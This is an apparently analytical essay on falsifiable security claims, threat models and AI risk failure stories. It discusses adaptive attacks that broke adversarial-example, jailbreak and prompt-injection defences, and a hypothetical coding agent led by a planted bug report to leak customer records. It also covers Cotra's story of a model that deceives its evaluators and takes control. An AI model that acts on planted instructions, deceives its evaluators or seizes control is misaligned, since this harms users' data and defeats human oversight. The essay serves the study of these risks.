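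Companies could avoid most of the confusion without changing the term. The maker of the coding agent could write, "An outsider who can only file bug reports has almost no chance of getting customer records from our agent. We have not considered what a dishonest employee could do, or whether the agent might develop aims of its own." This is less reassuring than the original announcement, but the customer would know which risks the company had considered.

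## How an attacker model tests a security claim, and where it fails

Suppose the coding agent has been in use for a year and no outsider has obtained the customer records. This would not prove the maker's claim that the agent is secure, because the agent could have a serious vulnerability that no thief has found yet. A single theft would be enough to show that the agent was insecure.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes an inherent asymmetry. People can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because it could always fail later. Herley assumes only that people recognize a bad outcome when it happens. That assumption can fail, since a thief may copy records without anyone noticing, but dropping it makes security even harder to observe.

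### Advice that no evidence can refute

Much security advice has the form "without X, you are not secure". One example is the claim that no six-letter password is secure. Refuting it would require a six-letter password that is secure, but if nobody has guessed a password so far, the adviser can always reply that somebody eventually will. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and even this doesn't refute the claim.

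Herley proves the point with sets. Let Y be the set of all systems that will never suffer a bad outcome, and let X be the set of systems that follow the advice. The two claims people tend to confuse are:

- X is necessary for security: everything in Y is also in X.
- X is sufficient for security: everything in X is also in Y.

To refute the claim that following a piece of security advice is necessary, someone would have to present a system that is secure without following it. Nobody can do this, because nobody can observe that a system is secure. The claim that following the advice is sufficient can be refuted by a single system that followed it and still suffered a bad outcome, such as a theft, which is easy to recognize.

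The weaker claim that X improves security is also hard to refute. Suppose people who do X suffer just as many thefts as people who don't. A supporter of X can answer that it protects against an attack that hasn't happened yet, just as lifeboats make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. Or the attack may be so rare that the comparison included too few people to show a difference. If it affects one user in a million per year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to see an effect.

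Herley's partial remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which X should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and no difference appears, the claim is false. The conditions have to be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because a supporter can always say that the attackers so far lacked motivation.

When advice can't be refuted, the list of rules only grows, because a new attack is a reason to add a rule but no evidence is a reason to remove one. People can end up with rules they can't follow. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a theft at one company from exposing a customer's account at another. But a person who treats this as necessary, and has 100 accounts with random 40-bit passwords, must remember 4,525 random bits: 4,000 for the passwords and 525 to match each password to its account. Herley compares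 this to memorizing the first 1,362 places of π. He concludes that nobody gets any feedback on whether password rules work, not that the rules are worthless.

### A claim that one attack can refute

A developer can avoid this problem by claiming only that her defence works against a stated class of attackers. Carlini and colleagues argue that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict them. Without a threat model, they write, claims about defences are often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify.

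A developer might say only that her image classifier "resists attack". If somebody fools it with a sticker, she can answer that she didn't mean stickers, and she can make a similar excuse after every later attack. If she instead accepts that every attack counts, anyone with access to her computer can refute her by scrambling the classifier's parameters, and neither outcome teaches us anything about the classifier.

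Once the person making a security claim states the attacker's goals, knowledge and powers, everyone can tell which attacks would count against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a complete claim: the classifier labels 90 percent of images correctly when the attacker knows everything about it and changes no pixel by more than 0.031 (about 8/255). An attack within these limits that reduces the accuracy to 60 percent disproves the claim.

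If a claim allows for a small probability of failure, one successful attack may be luck. Suppose the coding agent's maker claims that no bug report the thief could write has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the agent release customer records. A tester who finds a report that works in 40 of 50 attempts has refuted the claim. Failed attempts are much weaker evidence. If she tries one report 3,000 times without success, she can be about 95 percent confident that it works less than one time in 1,000, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. She still doesn't know how often the reports she hasn't tried would work, and the claim covers those too.

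Stating a threat model therefore doesn't remove Herley's asymmetry, but it gives developers a claim that evidence can count against. Carlini and colleagues accept that the most a developer can do is try as hard as possible to break her own defence and fail. They warn that this is difficult after months of trying to make the defence work, and that an attack often fails only because the person running it made a mistake.

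They also require adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence being tested. Reusing attacks that worked against older defences is not enough, since the new defence may stop only those attacks.

Explicit limits let readers catch some bad tests without running an attack. If a developer reports that an attacker who knows the whole model succeeded less often than one who sees only the labels it outputs, something is wrong with her tests. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this "hardness inversion" and found worrying examples in published papers.

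### The record in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have refuted many such claims, partly because the developers published their limits. Athalye and colleagues examined nine methods from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers argued that their methods withstood an attacker with full access to the model, although one presented its method as a way to detect attacks, not as a defence. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences with mathematical proofs and one claimed to resist only less knowledgeable attackers.

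Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the nine defences completely and one partially. They stayed within the limits each paper had set, although exceeding them would often have been easy. One defence's accuracy under attack fell from 80 percent to 30 percent. Another's fell from 32.8 percent to zero, although its developers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally "impossible".

The claims held for the other two methods, both of which train the classifier on adversarial examples. In Athalye and colleagues' tests, one kept 47 percent accuracy at the usual limit of 0.031, and the other kept 15 percent at about half that limit. The second method's developers had claimed only 16 percent because they had tested it with a strong attack. A reader comparing the published figures would have ranked it below several defences that later failed.

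Such tests take a lot of work even when the limits are clear. Only four of the nine defences had complete source code available at the time. Carlini and colleagues say that the team spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

Developers then began to test their defences more thoroughly. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defences that developers had tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But Tramèr and colleagues got around all 13 of the recent defences they examined from three leading conferences, again keeping to the limits for which each developer had claimed robustness.

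Most of the defences were no better than no defence, though the attacks did not always reduce accuracy to zero. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all the developers beforehand. All but one team replied, and those that did acknowledged that the attacks worked. Because Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, 13 out of 13 isn't an estimate of how many published defences fail. The result does show that a developer's own adaptive tests are weak evidence, since almost all of these developers had run some.

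The same problem has since appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its developer's rules, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. For one defence, the reported attack success rate was 2 percent on a fixed set of attacks, but it rose to 96 percent against an adaptive attack.

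Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. At least one participant succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated attack succeeded in 69 percent of them. The comparison favours the humans, because only one of them had to succeed. But a defence has to withstand all its attackers, so a company that relied on the automated test alone would have missed almost a third of the failures.

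These results are refutations in a slightly looser sense than those of the 2018 and 2020 studies. Nasr and colleagues defined three levels of access for their attackers, from full knowledge of the model to seeing only its output, and assumed plenty of computing power. They generally reused the developers' benchmarks, but this doesn't ensure that the attacker has the same powers.

One defence relies on a hidden instruction that the attacker presumably doesn't know. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence succeeded 95 percent of the time. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the developers should have planned for an attacker who knows the design, though they might call that test unfair. An attacker with no knowledge of the defence still succeeded 76 percent of the time.

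The success rates apply to the models Nasr and colleagues used, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and are not estimates for current products. Their criticism of testing methods applies more broadly. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also notes that many academic evaluations use attacks that don't adapt to the defence.

A defence can still be useful after someone refutes the claim made for it. Nasr and colleagues think that filters that look for planted instructions are worth having because they block some unsophisticated attacks. The coding agent's maker could reasonably install one, as long as it didn't tell customers that the filter would stop a determined thief.

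### Precise limits on an unrealistic attacker

A security claim can be true and precise but nearly useless if no real attacker would stay within the limits it assumes. Gilmer and colleagues made this criticism of research on adversarial examples. They estimated that well over fifty papers used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues called the rules "toy games" that did not relate to any specific security concern.

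They looked for real systems whose attackers would face various restrictions.

| What the attacker may submit | Realistic example |
|---|---|
| A version that nobody can distinguish from the original | They found no compelling example. |
| Any version that keeps the content | A pirate streams a boxing match and crops the picture to evade a copyright filter. |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A banned visitor wears a disguise that deceives both a face-recognition camera and the guards. |
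| Anything that carries a certain message or function | A spammer designs an advertisement that gets past an email filter. |
| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face. |

The usual pixel limit comes closest to the first row, but it isn't a good measure of what people can distinguish. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but measured this way it is a large change for most pictures. An attacker may prefer a subtle change because it takes longer to discover, but if he can't find one that works, he can usually make a more obvious one.

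Researchers often motivated the rules with an attacker who alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. This attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, so he has no reason to spend weeks calculating an invisible change. Gilmer and colleagues show a photograph of a fallen stop sign and note that this attack works every time, in any light, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also blows them over.

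An irrelevant defence may even do harm by making a classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Consider some invented figures that are close to those in the studies of small photographs. An ordinary classifier labels 95 percent of unaltered images correctly but none of the attacked ones. A defended classifier labels 87 percent of unaltered images and 47 percent of attacked ones correctly. If q is the share of images that somebody has attacked, the two make equally many errors when

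0.08 × (1 − q) = 0.47 × q

which gives q ≈ 0.145. If every error costs the same, the defence therefore helps only if attackers have altered at least one image in seven. That might be realistic for a spam filter but hardly for road signs.

Carlini and colleagues defend the pixel limit on the grounds that a classifier which fails this test will almost certainly fail broader ones. That is a good reason for researchers to study it, but it doesn't help a company that wants to tell customers its product has passed. Gilmer and colleagues don't object to studying small changes for other reasons, such as understanding how neural networks work. They want researchers to state their reason and, if it is security, to give at least one realistic example.

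### An exclusion that came to matter

A threat model can also be realistic when engineers write it and become too narrow later. The internet's technical standards appear in documents called RFCs, each of which must have a section on security. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (RFC 3552; Rescorla and Korver, 2003) explains how to write that section and describes the threat model that protocol designers should normally use.

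In this model, the attacker can secretly read, remove, change or forge any message on the network, but has not taken over the computers at either end. Rescorla and Korver excluded such takeovers because protecting against them is "extraordinarily difficult", though they noted that designers can limit the damage. In a January 2020 email in the thread *Possible new IAB program on Internet trust model evolution*, Rescorla recalled that he and his colleagues had been documenting an existing consensus rather than inventing a new model.

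Seventeen years after the guidelines appeared, *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) argued that the model was still valid but no longer sufficient alone. One reason was the model's success, since encryption now protected most traffic on many networks and attackers had turned to easier targets, including the computers at either end. Personal information typically leaked from compromised servers rather than from intercepted messages.

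Arkko and Farrell also gave examples of endpoints that worked against their users. App stores sometimes distributed malicious software despite their curators' efforts. Some services that promised to route a customer's traffic through a particular country misrepresented where their computers were. In 2011 an attack affected 4.5 million home modems in Brazil. Many websites tracked their visitors for advertisers, which doesn't require a break-in.

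The coding agent has the same weakness. Its connection to the customer database may be encrypted so well that an eavesdropper on the network learns nothing. But the agent is one of the two endpoints, and the thief's bug report gets it to send him the records. A claim about the connection that used the 2003 threat model would still be true while this happened.

Several people tried to revise the model. Arkko and Farrell (2021) proposed specific additions in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread [sic] model*, and rewrote their general argument as *Internet Threat Model Evolution* (2021). Lazanski (2021), in *A User-Focused Internet Threat Model*, proposed a version that included the security of endpoints. In September 2022, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) closed Model-T, its programme on the subject, but wrote that the topic was still important and suggested continuing on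 other mailing lists and in separate documents. The next month, McFadden and Reid (2022) tried again in *Internet Threat Model*.

Arkko and Farrell's two 2021 drafts and McFadden and Reid's draft all expired without becoming RFCs. Internet drafts expire after six months unless renewed, so this doesn't mean that anybody refuted their arguments. A document on a much narrower subject, the numeric identifiers that protocols use, did update the 2003 guidelines, according to the IETF, which develops the standards.

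The exclusion was reasonable in 2003. Designers had plenty of unencrypted traffic to protect, and a requirement to withstand compromised computers might have stopped them from finishing anything. Because Rescorla and Korver stated the exclusion openly, Arkko and Farrell could quote it and explain what had changed. If Rescorla and Korver had promised only "secure communication" in the guidelines, critics would first have had to work out whether that included the computers at either end.

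### When the real system differs from the model

A threat model may describe realistic attackers and still be wrong about the system. Suppose the coding agent's engineers assume that it can't send data outside the company. Testers plant thousands of texts in a copy of the system built to this description, and no records get out. But the version the company uses still has an old connection open to an outside error-reporting service. The test results are correct for the copy, but they don't show that the version in use is safe from the thief.

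A mathematical proof can't show how well a model fits reality, because it can't contain more information about the world than its assumptions do. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, stress that only observation can show this. Their example is predicting how fast an object will fall by assuming there is no air. The prediction is accurate for a brick but not for a feather, though the mathematics is the same.

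Carlini and colleagues prefer proof to testing where possible, but explain that the available proofs about neural networks generally covered only a specific set of images. A developer might prove that no permitted change to any of 10,000 test photographs will fool her classifier, but that proof doesn't cover the next photograph a customer takes.

Occasionally a difference between the model and the system helps the defender. One defence that Athalye and colleagues tested replaces each image with the closest match that another neural network can generate. In theory, a perfect version of this defence would have failed on every image. The real program finds approximate matches, and its errors interfered with the attack, which succeeded only 45 percent of the time. The developers could not reasonably have claimed this as a security feature, because a more accurate version of the program would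 have been easier to attack.

### A conditional claim and a record of its assumptions

A security claim with an attacker model is a conditional statement. For the coding agent, the claim might be: "If strangers can only file bug reports, and the agent can send data only to the addresses on this list, then no stranger has more than one chance in 1,000 of obtaining customer records." The tester can refute the claim by keeping to both conditions and obtaining the records more often than it allows. Without the conditions, she and the maker could argue indefinitely about whether her attack was fair.

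If one of the conditions is false, however, the statement may remain true even though the customers lose their data. A thief who gets the records through the forgotten error-reporting service shows that the list was wrong to omit that service, but he doesn't refute the statement, which covered only what was on the list. The maker can truthfully say that nobody has broken the agent within its threat model, and the customers can reply that they never wanted a guarantee that depended on such conditions.

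Herley distinguishes assumptions about what attackers can't do from assumptions about what they can do. False assumptions of the first kind are more likely to come to light. If the engineer assumes that no thief can get the database password and one does, a theft may reveal her mistake. If she assumes that thieves can write to the agent's private task file and none of them can, no event will show that she was too cautious, and she may pay for an unnecessary defence for years.

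The attacker model provides a list of assumptions that someone can check. An administrator can compare the agent's permitted addresses with the connections that are actually open without knowing how to attack AI systems. The administrator has to repeat the check whenever the company changes the agent's access, because the tester's results apply only to the access the agent had during the test.

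## Whether failure stories can test a safety claim

Suppose the maker of the coding agent takes the alignment researcher's failure story seriously. It has a person check every change the agent writes and refuses to widen the agent's access, so events can no longer unfold there as she described. The maker then announces that its agent will not cause a catastrophe. A sceptic might reply:

1. An observation tests a claim only if some result would force people to withdraw the claim.
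2. A claim with an attacker model covers every attacker in a class, so one successful attack refutes it.
3. A failure story describes one path to harm, and blocking that path leaves the others open.
4. Failure stories therefore support a safety claim only if somebody has shown that the set of stories is complete.
5. Nobody has shown this, so the stories give the announcement no support.

The maker claims that every path from today's world avoids a catastrophe caused by its agent, whereas the researcher claims that some path ends in one. If she is right, the maker's claim is false. Refuting her rules out only the path she described, and the maker may still know nothing about the others.

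A security tester can carry out a successful attack in an afternoon and show the customer records as proof. Nobody can stage the final outcome of an AI risk researcher's failure story, and if it actually happened, the evidence would come too late to be useful.

### What a complete list would contain

Nuclear engineers argued about completeness long before AI researchers did. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, ask three questions about any course of action: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They define the risk as the whole set of answers:

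R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. With invented figures, part of the list for the coding agent might look like this:

| Scenario | Probability per year | Damage | Probability of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a project by mistake. | 0.1 | $100,000 | 0.111 |
| An outsider obtains the customer records. | 0.01 | $10 million | 0.011 |
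| The agent sabotages the product for reasons of its own. | 0.001 | $1 billion | 0.001 |

The last column is the running total of the probabilities from the bottom up, assuming that only one of these events happens in a year. Plotting it against damage gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. They prefer the curve to an expected loss like van Oorschot's because a single number leaves out too much. A one-in-ten chance of losing $100,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million both give an expected loss of $10,000 a year, but only the second could bankrupt a small company.

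Paté-Cornell (2025) still cites the definition in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* for the rule that an analyst should calculate both the probability and the consequences of each scenario.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US assessment of nuclear accidents, had raised the sceptic's objection. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase it as a worry about the scenarios nobody has thought of, since the true list is infinite and any analysis is finite. They concede the point but deny that it counts against building reactors, because any alternative also has an infinite list of scenarios.

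They then add scenario N + 1 to the list to cover everything the analysts haven't thought of, which makes the list complete by definition. This replaces the unanswerable complaint that the list is incomplete with a question about probability, though they admit it looks like a trick. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a current engineering text, describes adding the same "other" scenario as common practice.

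To estimate its probability, Kaplan and Garrick use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The evidence is that no such accident has happened yet, because otherwise it would be on the list by name. If accidents occur at random at a steady yearly rate φ, and none has happened in T years, then

new probability of φ ∝ old probability of φ × e^(−φT)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that unforeseen accidents happen once in 100 years of running a reactor or once in 10,000. After 500 such years without one, the probability of the higher rate has fallen from 50 percent to about 0.7 percent.

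The calculation doesn't help with AI systems that nobody has run. When T is zero, the last factor equals 1, so the analyst's probability doesn't change. She could instead count the years in which companies have run weaker agents, but Kaplan and Garrick pool experience only from similar plants, and people disagree about how similar future agents will be to today's.

Operating experience also doesn't settle whether a risk analysis is complete. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) looked back on more than 60 years in the field and named incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis, even for nuclear power. He blamed choice more than ignorance. For example, analysts know how to model a plant's recovery after an accident but often don't because no regulation requires it. He considered global catastrophes harder to analyze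 because people have no direct experience of most of them.

### Where the sceptic's argument is too strong

Security engineers have no reliable way to tell when a threat analysis is finished, so they could not meet a requirement to list every threat either. An attacker model avoids this problem by specifying what the attacker can do but not how, so the engineer's claim covers even planted texts that nobody has thought of.

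The sceptic is right that the attacker model gives her a claim that one attack can refute. But her evidence covers only the texts that somebody has tried, so the search is incomplete. This is how so many defences against adversarial examples failed after their developers had tested them.

Most stories are chains of steps, though the sceptic also treats each one as a single unit. Blocking one step blocks the whole chain, and the same step may occur in many chains. If ten stories all require the agent to deploy unreviewed code, preventing this blocks all ten, along with any story not yet written that has the same requirement. The maker then needs a good argument that every path to the harm includes deploying unreviewed code, instead of a complete list of stories.

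Such arguments can be wrong. Joseph Carlsmith thinks unintended AI behaviour is most likely to cause an existential catastrophe through power-seeking. He reasons that people should be able to contain the damage from an AI that doesn't seek power, because it won't resist when they try to stop it. But in the account of gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues, people lose control without any AI needing to seek power. A company that had prevented all power-seeking could not use Carlsmith's reasoning to rebut that account.

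Even one incomplete story can suggest a test that refutes a safety claim, but the story alone doesn't refute it. Suppose an agent's maker says the agent can't deploy unreviewed code, and a researcher's story includes a step where it does. A tester sets up a copy of the company's system to see whether the agent can take that step. If the code goes out, the maker has to withdraw the claim, even though nobody has come near a catastrophe. If it doesn't, the maker has learned something about that one step but can't conclude that the agent is safe.

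Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the demand for completeness against the optimist. They ask how humanity would survive for a few thousand years and find four main answers:

- Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Humanity bans the research that would make AI so powerful.
- AI becomes that powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
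- People reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Someone who thinks there is no serious danger has to believe that at least one survival story will hold, and can't just dismiss stories of destruction as speculative. Each survival story has its own difficulty. For example, a ban needs worldwide agreement even though every participant would gain by breaking it.

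Cappelen and colleagues conclude that ruling out a significant risk requires unreasonable confidence in these stories. Whether that is true depends on what counts as significant. Humanity is lost only if all four stories fail, so the probability of losing humanity is the product of each story's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each story a 68 percent chance of succeeding on that condition arrives at 0.32⁴, or about 1 percent. These estimates may be too optimistic, but 68 percent is not extreme confidence. Even so, a 1 percent chance of losing humanity is far too high to support a safety claim.

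### Six premises and a number

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith tried to make his account open to challenge by breaking it into premises and estimating how likely each was to be true by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones were. The account concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would affect them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy.

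| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost. | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so. | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
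| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent. He chose 2070 partly because many of his readers should live to see whether he was right. They can use some of the evidence sooner, because the premises come in order. A reader who becomes certain of the first premise and keeps her other estimates the same should raise the total from 5.1 to 7.9 percent. If she becomes certain of the second as well, the total rises to 9.9 percent.

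In May 2022, about a year after making the report public, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate was now above 10 percent. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which of his beliefs had changed. His original total varied from about 0.1 to 40 percent depending on whether he used low or high estimates for each premise, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, partly with his mood.

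Critics of multiplying the probabilities of premises usually say that the result is too low. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate later ones, or may hesitate to call anything 99 percent certain. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where Carlsmith collected responses to his report, pointed out that adding ten unnecessary premises at 99 percent each would lower a total to about 90 percent of its value. The DeepMind reviewers also suspected a downward bias. The catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, for example if somebody deploys a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith therefore calls the product a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two.

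He also points out that using very few premises can hide how much has to go wrong, which would make the estimate too high. As a check, he reduced the six premises to three and got 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, again about 5 percent. This is weak confirmation, as he more or less admits, because he was already used to his original six numbers.

The reviewers' experience suggests that the format affects the final estimate. One reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, multiplied his probabilities and got 0.4 percent, which surprised him because he would have predicted a couple of percent. When 21 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, later reviewed the report, their survey included a question about whether the product of their probabilities differed from the answer they would have given directly.

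The reviewers disagreed by far more than the format could plausibly explain. The philosopher David Thorstad put the total at 0.00002 percent, or one in five million. Soares called 5 percent "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Kaplan and Garrick hold that rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same risk. The reviewers had all read the same report, so either their background knowledge differed greatly or some of them were not being rational.

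A company could not base a safety claim on figures that range from one in five million to more than one in ten. The premises are more useful than the overall figure, because two people can use them to find where they disagree and what they could look at next. For instance, a critic can say briefly that they accept that people will want to build such systems but think trillion-dollar failures would lead to effective correction.

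### Four levels of AI capability

The other attempt starts from the security sense of the term. Beren Millidge (2022) complained that AI safety work is often vague about the threat model its techniques should withstand. People tend to assume either a scaled-up version of current AI or a superintelligence that knows practically everything. He proposed four levels:

1. An AI built by scaling up current techniques. It knows most of what humans know but learns mainly by trial and error and copes poorly with unfamiliar situations.
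2. An AI with significant advances on those techniques. It can find an algorithm in a research paper, write code for it and run the code, and it does better when it has more time to compute.
3. A superintelligence with the scientific output of a whole civilization. It still needs new data for some inventions and can't break the known limits of computation.
4. AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter described, with unlimited computing power. It can search through all possible programs for one that defeats the defence.

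A designer who claims that her defence withstands any AI on the first level is making a claim about a whole class, as the engineer does. A single first-level AI that got past the defence would refute the claim. She can also admit that she has no defence against AIs on the third level, and the rest of her work will still have value.

The levels describe an AI's knowledge and powers, but not its goals or what it has access to. The boundaries between them are also unclear. Today's coding agents owe much to scaling, which suggests the first level, but they write and run code, which Millidge reserved for the second. If such an agent defeats a defence meant for the first level, the designer can say that it already belonged on the second. To prevent this, she would have to set a measurable boundary before the test, such as a score on particular tasks.

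### Why detail makes a story more convincing and less likely

A good story seems more probable as its author adds causes and motives, although every addition makes it less probable. The rule is simple:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

A flood caused by an earthquake can't be more likely than a flood, because every flood caused by an earthquake is a flood. People often judge the more specific event to be more likely, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In experiments published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave different groups different versions of the same question, so nobody could compare them.

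In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both the same suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the suspension and the invasion together.

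In one study, 245 students made the same mistake when estimating the probability of a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Their average estimate was 2.2 percent, but 3.1 percent when the question added a California earthquake as the cause.

Motives have a similar effect. Students read about a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling and ranked possible conclusions of a police investigation by likelihood. They ranked "Mr. P. killed one of his employees" lower than a version that added that he did it to stop the man talking to the police. Failure stories often supply a motive, such as an AI's desire to avoid correction, and that alone may make a reader more convinced.

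Wording can reduce the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of the students gave the narrower group the higher figure. This fell to 25 percent when the question was about 100 particular men, and to 11 percent when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when people reason about frequencies. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins reviews the dispute with some sympathy for Gigerenzer's view. It might therefore help to ask in how many of 1,000 possible futures a failure story comes true, although nobody can count those futures.

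Yudkowsky applies the finding to predictions about technology in *Burdensome Details*, where he interrupts an imaginary forecast of an arms race to ask how the speaker knows that China will be involved. Christiano guessed in his exchange with Nanda that people write so few concrete stories partly because "anything concrete is almost certainly wrong", so they prefer to be vague. He added that it is demoralizing to publish something that a better-informed reader will immediately recognize as wrong.

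Readers can therefore overrate an argument told as a story, because each vivid detail makes it more convincing, and underrate the same argument given as a list of premises, because multiplying in each premise's probability lowers the total. Tversky and Kahneman also noted that relying on scenarios makes an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. A reader might thus overrate the one catastrophe she has read about and underrate the chance of a catastrophe of any kind.

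Detail makes a failure story easier to test. "AI might get out of control" is more likely to be true than any particular story about how it would happen, but nobody knows what to measure to test it. A detailed story that is almost certainly wrong can still be useful if its author says which details the conclusion depends on.

### Cotra's story as a specification

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) tells the story of an invented company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks and rewards it based on human feedback. Magma then uses many copies of Alex to speed up science and technology. As the copies transform the world, people quickly lose track of what the copies are doing, and Alex eventually seizes control. Cotra calls this exact sequence very unlikely, but argues that a more realistic version would end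 the same way unless it changed one of three assumptions: that companies race ahead, that this training method keeps working as models grow, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover.

If all three assumptions hold, Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not. She finds the assumption about training plausible, but adopts the other two only as a starting point for discussion. Her argument doesn't apply to a company that takes more than basic precautions, but this doesn't show that those precautions work.

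The table below rearranges her story as a specification for testers.

| Part | Entry for Alex | Does the story supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Development assumptions | Racing companies, training that keeps working as models grow, and only basic precautions | Yes |
| Goals | As much reward as possible, or some other aim | Partly. Cotra leaves both open. |
| Knowledge | How Magma designed and trained it, and how its designers think | Yes |
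| Powers | Creative long-term planning, and many copies at work at once | Partly. The number of copies and their permissions need inventing. |
| What it can affect | Only Magma's servers during training, and the outside world through the internet later | In outline. The particular systems need inventing. |
| Scope exclusions | Teams of specialized models, a world that earlier AI has already transformed, and stronger precautions | Partly. Somebody has to decide whether human misuse of Alex counts. |
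| Harm | AI systems permanently take control from humans | Yes, but testers need a smaller event to look for. |

The gaps are mostly in the practical details. Cotra wanted to explain why a model like Alex would turn against people, and its permissions hardly matter to that explanation. The DeepMind reviewers even thought she had included some unnecessary details. But a tester can't begin without knowing which passwords Alex has.

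Once she does, the rows on goals, knowledge and powers form an attacker model with Alex as the attacker. The claim that training would produce an Alex is a separate prediction that needs its own evidence. Cotra divides the story into five steps, but someone still has to work out which observations would count against them.

| Step | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Training makes Alex competent and, as far as evaluators can tell, safe. | Ordinary safety training fails to stop everyday misbehaviour, so companies can't sell the models. |
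| Alex becomes a creative planner. | Models stop getting better at long projects, however many tasks they train on. |
| Alex understands how its training works. | Otherwise capable models know little about how developers train and assess them. |
| Evaluators make mistakes, so Alex gets more reward by deceiving them and learns to do so. | Evaluators mistakenly reward a wrong answer, and models go on giving the right one. |
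| When human control slips, Alex tries to take over. | Models that have exploited errors in their rewards still leave people in control when they could take it. |

Good behaviour is weak evidence against the last two steps, because a model that is deceiving its evaluators will also behave well. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is deceptive. An honest model would pass her test 95 percent of the time, and a skilled deceiver would always pass. If the model passes, the probability that it is deceptive rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.95), or about 21 percent. If a deceptive model would instead fail half the time, a pass lowers the probability to about 12 percent.

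Tests of weaker models can therefore be more informative than tests of stronger ones. Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for early cases of misaligned power-seeking that people notice and correct. He expects fewer of them as models become more capable, whether or not the models have become safer. Their absence could mean that the story is wrong or that it has reached its fourth step.

Some believers would not abandon the story over a few negative results. Rose Hadshar interviewed six researchers who worked on the risk, none of them sceptics, for *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023). Several said experimental evidence made up only a small part of their reasons for concern. They relied more on conceptual arguments, which are also open to dispute. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to the mathematical results that some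 people cite to argue that AI systems will seek power.

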